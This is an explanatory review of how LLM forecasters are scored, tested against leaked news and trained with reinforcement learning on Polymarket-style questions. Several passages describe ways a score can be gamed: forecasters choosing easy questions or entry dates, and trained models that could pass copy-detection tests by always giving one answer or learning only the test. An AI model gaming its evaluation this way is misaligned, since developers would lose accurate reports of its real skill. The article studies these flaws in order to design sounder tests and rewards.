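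When human forecasters copy the crowd's forecast, they can make it a worse benchmark. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) estimated that someone who unthinkingly entered the community's forecast on every Metaculus question could reach the top 100 within a few months. Forecasters who do this rarely return to update, so their old entries slow the crowd forecast's response to news. Metaculus has since replaced the points system behind that ranking, and many of its tournaments now hide the crowd's forecast for an opening period.

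Evaluators should use outcomes over many questions to judge which forecaster is more accurate. A crowd's forecasts are more useful for finding, within days, the updates that deserve a closer look.

### Scoring well without forecasting well

A forecaster can improve their average score by choosing easy questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. The minister question falls in this range after the rumour, when a perfect forecast of 43% has an expected score of 0.245.

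The choice of questions can easily affect a score more than the choice of model. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six older models 3,000 Polymarket questions without search. On the later questions, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while forecasting the overall rate of "yes" answers for every question would have scored 0.216. One of those models, Opus 4.1, scored 0.102 on geopolitics but 0.205 on sports. The exact gap means little because there were only 34 geopolitics questions. Still, two models' scores are clearly not comparable unless both answered the same questions.

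Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing when to enter. If a scorer averages only the days on which a forecaster had an active forecast, someone who joins ten days before the deadline and uses the deadline formula scores about 0.0002 when the minister stays, compared with 0.014 for someone who uses the same formula all quarter. Metaculus averages over the question's whole life and gives zero points for the days before a first forecast, so latecomers miss any points they could have earned on those days. Developers who test language models can avoid both problems by fixing the questions and the dates themselves.

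Questions that close early cause a subtler distortion. In the worked example the minister left on the last day, but a real question closes as soon as she resigns. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it hasn't happened by then it won't, but the question stays open for the rest of the year. Suppose the scorer averages only over the days the question was open. The first two weeks then make up the whole score if the event happens, and only 2/52 of it if not. A forecaster who says $p$ for two weeks and 0% afterwards can expect to score

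$$0.1\,(1-p)^2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{52}\,p^2$$

which is lowest at $p$ = 74%. Someone who believes 10% does best by saying 74%. Sempere and Lawsen found forecasts that looked too high at the start of a Good Judgment Open question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, though they doubt that anyone was exploiting the rule deliberately.

The remedy is to divide the total score by the question's scheduled length and add nothing for the days after it closes. The best answer is then 10% again. Metaculus does this, but the drawback is that a correct forecast on a question that closes early earns surprisingly few points. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the original flaw during the IARPA tournament, but other participants voted against fixing it.

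Calibration is even easier to achieve without skill, as the forecaster who says 20% about every minister shows. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) points to procedures that guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever happens, without any knowledge of the subject.

Foster and Hart split the Brier score into two parts. The *calibration* part measures how far each stated probability is from how often events given that probability happened. The *refinement* part measures how mixed the outcomes are among events given the same probability, and only knowledge of the subject can lower it. Calibration errors can be fixed later by replacing each forecast with the fraction of past events given that forecast that came true. Tao and colleagues found that the average of their four models was only about half as good as the market at telling likely events from unlikely ones, though a calibration chart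 alone would have made the two look equal because they were equally well calibrated.

### When replayed news gives away the answer

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often test models on past events and try to show them only the news available at the time. The obvious method is to search the web today and keep only pages dated before the forecast.

Tao and colleagues tested this on 60 questions that had already settled. They repeated each question's last searches after the event, with and without the search services' date filters. A language model that knew the outcomes then judged whether the results nearly revealed the answer.

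| Search service | Questions given away, no filter | Questions given away, date filter | Gemini's Brier score with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Serper | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Parallel | 90% | no suitable filter | not tested |

*With the results that Tavily had returned before the events, the judge flagged 10% of questions and Gemini scored 0.224.*

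The 10% in the note is mostly false alarms and facts that were already public, so it roughly indicates the judge's error rate. The filters fail because web pages change and dates are unreliable. A sports site may publish a preview of a match, then replace it with the final score under the original date. Exa's filter also let through pages with no date, which made up 61% of its results.

Leaks are particularly harmful to tests of updating. A model that finds the leaked answer in January and jumps to 99% appears to update quickly. It would also pass the movement test, because a large jump to a correct answer removes as much uncertainty as it should.

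ForecastGym avoids the problem by saving search results while questions are still open. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on past questions even if nobody saved search results at the time. It uses an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, saved in monthly snapshots from January 2024 to January 2026. Each Polymarket question has a cutoff, normally the day before the market closed, and models can search only material written before it. Each forecast is scored against both the outcome and the market's price at the cutoff. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine small and mid-sized models tested, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179.

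The choice of questions makes this a weak test of how models handle rumours. It includes only the 216 markets where earlier posts strongly supported the side that turned out to be right, so a model that believes whatever it reads should do well. The test also balances the outcomes, although 83% of the original markets ended in "no", so a model with a sensible prior would start with too low a probability of "yes".

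A frozen archive controls what a model can look up, but not what it learned in training. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured recall from training by giving Llama 3.3 only a company's name and a date and asking whether the share price rose or fell. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the price soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of 99.99%. Its tendency to name a direction instead of answering "unknown" dropped almost to zero for dates after its training ended. Testers could likewise ask about a minister's resignation without supplying any news, and discard any question the model already seems able to answer from training.

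### A set of tests

Accuracy over time should be the main measure, because users care most about it. But a poor score could come from bad searches, bad weighing of evidence or bad luck, so a tester also needs to control what the model reads.

To test how a model handles duplicate news, a tester could show it the minister rumour, record its forecast, then add a reworded copy, which should not change the forecast. An irrelevant article, perhaps about a different country's finance minister, should also change nothing. Repeating the question with no new article shows how much of any change is random. The tester should then add a second report that is independent and equally strong, which should raise the forecast from 43% to 69%. Without this step, a model that never changed its forecast could pass. The instructions for *AlphaBet* include a fictional case in which a copied report justifies no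 change, and a warning not to assume that new reports are copies, but an example in a prompt doesn't test whether the model follows it.

| Measure | What it would miss alone | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Time-averaged accuracy, beside a market or crowd at the same moments | Why a forecaster did badly | Metaculus with people and bots, Tao and colleagues with models |
| Excess movement | A forecaster who ignores all news, or one who has seen the answer | Augenblick and Rabin with people and markets, Akke and colleagues with models |
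| Response to copies and irrelevant news | A model that never moves | Metales and colleagues and Shao and colleagues, for copies only |
| Speed of correction after a retraction | A model that ignored the original report | Chu, with facts in medical records instead of probabilities |

None of these studies measured how quickly a model's forecast recovers after a news story is withdrawn. A tester could run the same model under two conditions, one with a rumour and its retraction and one with neither. If the retraction carries no information of its own, the two forecasts should converge. If the rumour opens a gap of 23 points and 6 points remain the day after the retraction, about a quarter of the rumour's effect has survived. Both gaps should be averaged over every run, including those in which the rumour had no effect. Keeping only the runs where the forecast jumped would select for upward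 random errors, which fade by the next forecast and would make the correction look faster than it was.

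## Training models to update well

Developers can use a score to train a model as well as to judge it. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make better-scoring behaviour more likely. Forecasting suits this method because every resolved question has an outcome, and a proper scoring rule can compute a reward by comparing the forecast with that outcome.

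### Learning from outcomes

Most of the training studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each forecast's reward is its score minus the group's average. Training then makes forecasts with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely.

Suppose a model answers the question about the finance minister four times, and the right probability is 20%. The score is the negative Brier score, so higher is better.

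| Forecast | Reward if she stays | Reward if she leaves | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.13 | −0.32 | +0.043 |
| 20% | +0.10 | −0.15 | +0.053 |
| 40% | −0.02 | +0.13 | +0.013 |
| 60% | −0.22 | +0.33 | −0.108 |

If she stays, training favours a 10% forecast that she will leave, and if she leaves, it favours a 60% forecast. The correct forecast scores best only on average, so the model needs to practise on many questions whose answers it didn't already learn in its original training.

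### A news archive for practice

Ye and colleagues built Forecast-Dojo to supply such questions. It holds 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated news articles. The 1,338 training events closed before March 2026, and the 230 test events opened and closed after that. Each event has three to ten forecast dates, and the software can score every forecast immediately.

The researchers first trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to imitate the research and forecasts of one with 235 billion. Its Brier score on the test events, which can range from 0 (best) to 2, improved from 0.924 to 0.749. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771, so most of the improvement only brought the model up to that baseline.

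The way Ye and colleagues chose the practice material could also affect what a model learns about updating:

- They favoured dates on which the market moved or a lot of news appeared. A model therefore gets little practice at leaving a forecast alone on a quiet day.
- They removed near-identical articles, including those with the same title within seven days. This makes searching more efficient, but the model sees fewer of the copies that it would meet on the live web.
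- They dropped events where the market was already nearly certain of the outcome that occurred. Applied literally, this rule removes a 98% favourite that wins and keeps one that loses, which could teach a model to distrust strong favourites.

These are inferences from the design, and Ye and colleagues did not test for such effects.

### Scoring every dated forecast

*AlphaBet* describes using reinforcement learning to train GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on 1,028 of these events. The model was released on 28 July 2025, and all the training forecasts were for dates from August 2025 onwards, so it could not have memorised the outcomes.

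The model makes 16 separate attempts at each date. In each attempt, it searches the archive, reads articles, runs calculations if needed and gives a probability for every possible answer. The reward is the reversed Brier score, with small penalties for badly formatted answers. Training reinforces everything the model wrote in a better-than-average attempt, including its search queries, so it learns to research and forecast together. Training scores forecasts from every date against the same outcome, but compares each attempt only with the others from the same date, so a January forecast isn't penalized for having less news to draw on than one from March.

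| Version of GLM-4.5-Air | Brier score | Favourite answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.731 | 41.6% |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% |
| Trained on several dates, with notes | 0.630 | 49.3% |
| Trained on several dates, without notes | 0.626 | 50.5% |

*Results on the 230 test events.*

The best version roughly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.624 with the same tools (lower is better). The best version also improved from 0.612 to 0.528 on a second set of questions, FutureX. Polymarket's own prices scored a much better 0.498 on the 230 events, though traders could use information missing from the archive.

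Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. Compared with training on one date, it improved the Brier score by 0.072 when an event was more than two weeks from closing and by 0.017 in the last three days.

The improvement in this comparison may have come from more varied practice rather than from following one event over time. The single-date version trained on 1,028 combinations of event and date, while the other trained on 3,965. Both made the same number of attempts per training step, so the single-date version repeated each task nearly four times as often. Training on 3,965 different events with one date each would show whether the model benefits from revisiting an event or just from the variety.

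The most accurate version also forecasts from scratch at each date, without seeing the forecast it is replacing. It has learned to make a good forecast from the news available at the time, so any improvement in its updates is a by-product of better forecasting.

### Finding evidence and reading it

A forecast can be poor because the model missed some of the evidence or because it misjudged what it found. *AlphaBet* proves that the average losses from these two causes add up exactly to the gap between the model's expected score and the best possible one.

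Suppose the pages a model finds justify a probability of 43%, but the model gives 30%. The full archive would justify 60% in half of such cases and 26% in the other half. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, the missing pages add an average penalty of 0.17², or 0.029, and the misjudgement adds 0.13², or 0.017, for a total of 0.046.

To estimate how much each part improved, the researchers swapped evidence between models. They saved the articles that the untrained and trained versions found, then gave each set to several models that could not search.

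| Model making the forecast | Untrained version's articles | Trained version's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

*Brier scores. Lower is better.*

Every model forecast slightly better, by 0.011 to 0.016, with the articles the trained version found. Given the same articles, the trained version beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so using the articles better helped about four times as much as finding better ones.

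But more than half of that advantage, 0.035, was there when neither version had any articles. Much of what the model learned was therefore how to forecast sensibly without news, perhaps by using better base rates or being less confident. At most about 0.025 of the advantage came from weighing the news better. Making a good first estimate is still useful, and good human forecasters owe much of their accuracy to it, but it is a different skill from updating.

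### Notes that earn no credit

Training with notes took 2.3 times as long per step as training without them and gave no better results. The researchers suggest results didn't improve because the reward for a forecast never reaches the notes that helped produce it.

Suppose the model writes a note on 12 January that four outlets copied one newspaper's rumour. When a fifth outlet prints the story on 20 January, the note keeps the model from counting it again, and that day's forecast scores well. That score reinforces only what the model wrote on 20 January. Whether training reinforces the note depends on the score of the 12 January forecast, which might have been right or wrong for unrelated reasons. Training can therefore reinforce a useless note or discourage a useful one.

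The researchers propose crediting each note with the scores of later forecasts, but they have not tested this. These scores would be a noisy signal, because they also depend on everything the model found and wrote after the note.

### Why dividing by the spread distorts probabilities

The original form of GRPO also divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. This puts easy and hard questions on the same scale and works well for mathematics problems, which have one correct answer. But for forecasts, it changes which probability gets the best reward.

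In the example with four forecasts, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.14 if the minister stays and 0.25 if she leaves. Dividing the rewards by these numbers enlarges them much more when she stays. The average reward becomes 0.52 for a forecast of 10% and 0.48 for a forecast of 20%, so training now favours 10% even though 20% is right.

The error then feeds on itself. *AlphaBet* gives a formula for the probability that this kind of training really aims at, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by the spread of scores under that outcome. For a yes-or-no question where the model's forecasts cluster tightly around one value, the formula reduces to

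$$\text{odds aimed at} = \text{true odds} \times \text{odds the model currently gives}$$

When a model correctly forecasts 20%, its odds are 0.25, and the training target has odds of 0.25 × 0.25, a probability of about 6%. Once the model forecasts 6%, the target drops to 1.5%, and it keeps falling towards zero. For events that are more likely than not, forecasts rise towards 100% in the same way.

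Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this in a simulation with known probabilities. After training with the division, the model gave the lowest available probability to every event with a true probability below 50% and the highest to every event above 50%. The average gap between its forecasts and how often the events happened was 24 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points without the division. They then trained a small language model to predict the results of gene experiments, and the gap was 29 points with the division and 4 without it. In both tests, the model picked the more likely answer about as often with the division as without it, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem.

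When a question has more than two possible answers, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between answers. In the *AlphaBet* experiments, it made the model overconfident. When the reward was a logarithmic score, the model's Brier score after 39 training steps was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model had scored 0.731, so training with the division made its probabilities worse.

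### Market prices as the reward

Outcomes are a noisy training signal, and market prices are much less noisy. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained Qwen models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to match the prices of the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions. The models read a short summary of the news on each question.

Levy measured how closely the forecasts matched the prices, on a scale where numbers closer to zero are better. The smallest model improved from −1.66 to −0.42, and the other two finished at −0.31 and −0.41. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored −0.62. The small models came closer to market prices, but these scores don't measure whether they were better at predicting what happened.

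Levy also tested the effect of noise directly, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. A model rewarded for getting close to the answer was right about 75% of the time. In another version, Levy treated each answer as a probability, flipped a coin weighted by it and rewarded the model for predicting the flip. That model was right about 65% of the time, slightly worse than one rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly.

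When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real questions, the models ended up answering 50% every time. Levy blamed the noise, but those runs also divided rewards by their spread. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says this weakens the thesis's results on outcome training. AlphaBet shows that training on outcomes can work with undivided rewards, a larger model and far more computing power. A full AlphaBet run took 62 hours on 136 high-end chips, while Levy could train a small model on one chip in two to three hours.

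A model trained on market prices also learns the market's mistakes. If traders are slow to react to a type of news, the model gets the most reward for being equally slow, even when a faster update would be more accurate. Training on prices also doesn't teach a model to question what it reads. In one of Levy's examples, a summary wrongly concluded that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had been broken. A trained model gave a probability of 100%, while the market price was 0.6%.

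### Market moves after news

*Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used how far a market price moved after a news story, a signal closer to updating itself. It drew on about 12,800 day-to-day price changes from Kalshi and Polymarket, favouring volatile days with related news.

Nobody had labelled which story caused which price change, so a large language model did this in hindsight, using the price change to choose the article that best explained it, or none. A model with 8 billion parameters then learned to predict the change from that article and the recent prices. A separate model learned to choose the article without information about the change. If it finds no relevant article, the system predicts no change, as the martingale property requires.

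For price changes that the hindsight model had linked to news, the system predicted the direction correctly 84.5% of the time on Kalshi and 68.5% on Polymarket, compared with 71.1% and 53.4% for GPT-5.5 without special training. But the hindsight model had picked these cases after seeing the price change, so the news in them probably pointed clearly in the right direction. Across all test cases, the system's accuracy was 58.9% on Kalshi and 53.5% on Polymarket. Its errors in the size of the change were no smaller than GPT-5.5's, and on Polymarket several methods that used only past prices predicted the direction more accurately.

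This signal could teach a model to overreact. On Polymarket, 42% of large moves later reversed, compared with 17% on Kalshi. A model rewarded for predicting the first move learns to reproduce it whether or not the news justified it. The hindsight labels can also be wrong. In one case, the chance of Ethereum reaching $6,000 fell from 32% to 22.5%. The large model attributed the fall, which then reversed, to an article about Ethereum trading flat.

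### Imitating an ideal Bayesian

Where researchers can calculate the right update, they can train a model to copy it. Qiu, Sha and colleagues did this with a flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user whose preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time are hidden, then sees which flight the user prefers. A program that applies Bayes' rule exactly can work out the best recommendation in each round. Two of the researchers, van Steenkiste and Linzen, describe the method in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) as training a model to mimic that program's predictions.

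The program is often wrong in the early rounds, when it has little information, and the model learns to copy those wrong answers too, which turns out to be useful. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared this model with one trained on the flights users actually chose. The first model agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time and the second 69%, while guessing would give 33%. Part of the first model's advantage comes from having been trained to agree with the program.

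The first model's mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the program, it gave the program's least favoured flight an average probability of 17%, compared with 26% for the second model. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model, as Bayes' rule requires.

The difference probably arises because the Bayesian program's answer reflects what the evidence so far supported, while the user's true choice shows only what was right. The program's answer is therefore a less noisy training signal, much as a market price is less noisy than an outcome.

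This is hard to apply to news because nobody knows the true likelihood ratios of headlines. A developer could write a program that generates stories about an invented minister, with fixed rates for leaks, copies and denials, and calculate the right probability after each report. But a model trained on these stories would also learn the developer's assumptions. For instance, if the generated newspapers were all independent, the model would learn to multiply likelihood ratios that it should not multiply in real life.

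### Whether accuracy at every date is enough

In theory, scoring every dated forecast is enough to teach good updating. *AlphaBet* proves that a model gets the best expected score only if it gives the right probability at every date, based on all the news available by then. Such a model would show no excess movement and would ignore copied reports without a separate penalty.

Real training stops well short of that ideal, and outcomes are weak evidence of occasional mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly goes from 43% to 69% after reading a copy of the minister rumour. Showing from outcomes that 43% was better would take about 56 separate questions with this mistake, by the rough test of twice the standard error. If copies mislead the model on one question in 20, finding those 56 would take more than 1,100 questions, which is more than all the events in AlphaBet's training set. A tester can see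 the 26-point jump immediately by adding a copy and asking again.

AlphaBet measured accuracy at each date, but it did not test whether training reduced excess movement or made the model less likely to count copies of the same report as separate evidence.

### Penalties for bad updates

Besides rewarding accuracy, trainers could penalize bad updates. None of the training studies above did this, so the designs below are untested proposals.

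The simplest penalty is for the squared size of each update. It would make forecasts steadier, but it would also teach the model to underreact. If the penalty has a weight of $\lambda$ relative to the Brier score, a model that starts at $p$ when the right forecast is $r$ gets its best reward by saying

$$q = \frac{r + \lambda p}{1+\lambda}$$

When the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.5, a model that should go from 20% to 43% scores best by stopping at 35%. A heavier penalty keeps it closer to 20%.

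A penalty for *excess* movement wouldn't have this effect if trainers averaged the excess over many questions and penalised the square of that average. Excess movement averages zero for a perfect Bayesian, so the right forecasts would still earn the best reward. For a single update from $p$ to $q$, though, the excess equals $(2p-1)(p-q)$, which a model at 20% can always lower by moving towards 0%. Penalising each update separately would therefore teach models to become more confident in what they already believe.

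A trainer could discourage a model from reacting to copied articles by asking it the same question with and without a copy and penalising the squared difference between its answers. The trainer would not need to know how the event turned out, and a model that recognised copies would incur no penalty.

A model that always answers 20% would pass all of these tests. The reward for accuracy is supposed to prevent this, but it may be too small. In the minister example, responding correctly to the rumour improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0085, because the rumour appears in 14 quarters out of 100. If a copy follows every rumour and the model can't tell that it's a copy, the penalty for the squared 26-point jump averages 0.0097, so the model would score better by ignoring the news altogether.

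Trainers could counter this by including cases where the model should change its estimate. They could pair each story containing a copied report with a version in which the second report is independent, and reward the model for staying at 43% in the first and moving to 69% in the second. These stories would have to be invented, with known likelihood ratios, so that trainers know the right answers. Trainers would still use resolved questions to teach base rates and research. They would also need to vary the wording of both copied and independent reports, or the model could learn to treat identical sentences as the sign of a copy and miss copies that an outlet has reworded.

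The trainer should use some types of update, such as retractions, only for testing. A model that learned only to pass the copy test would probably handle retractions no better than before training.
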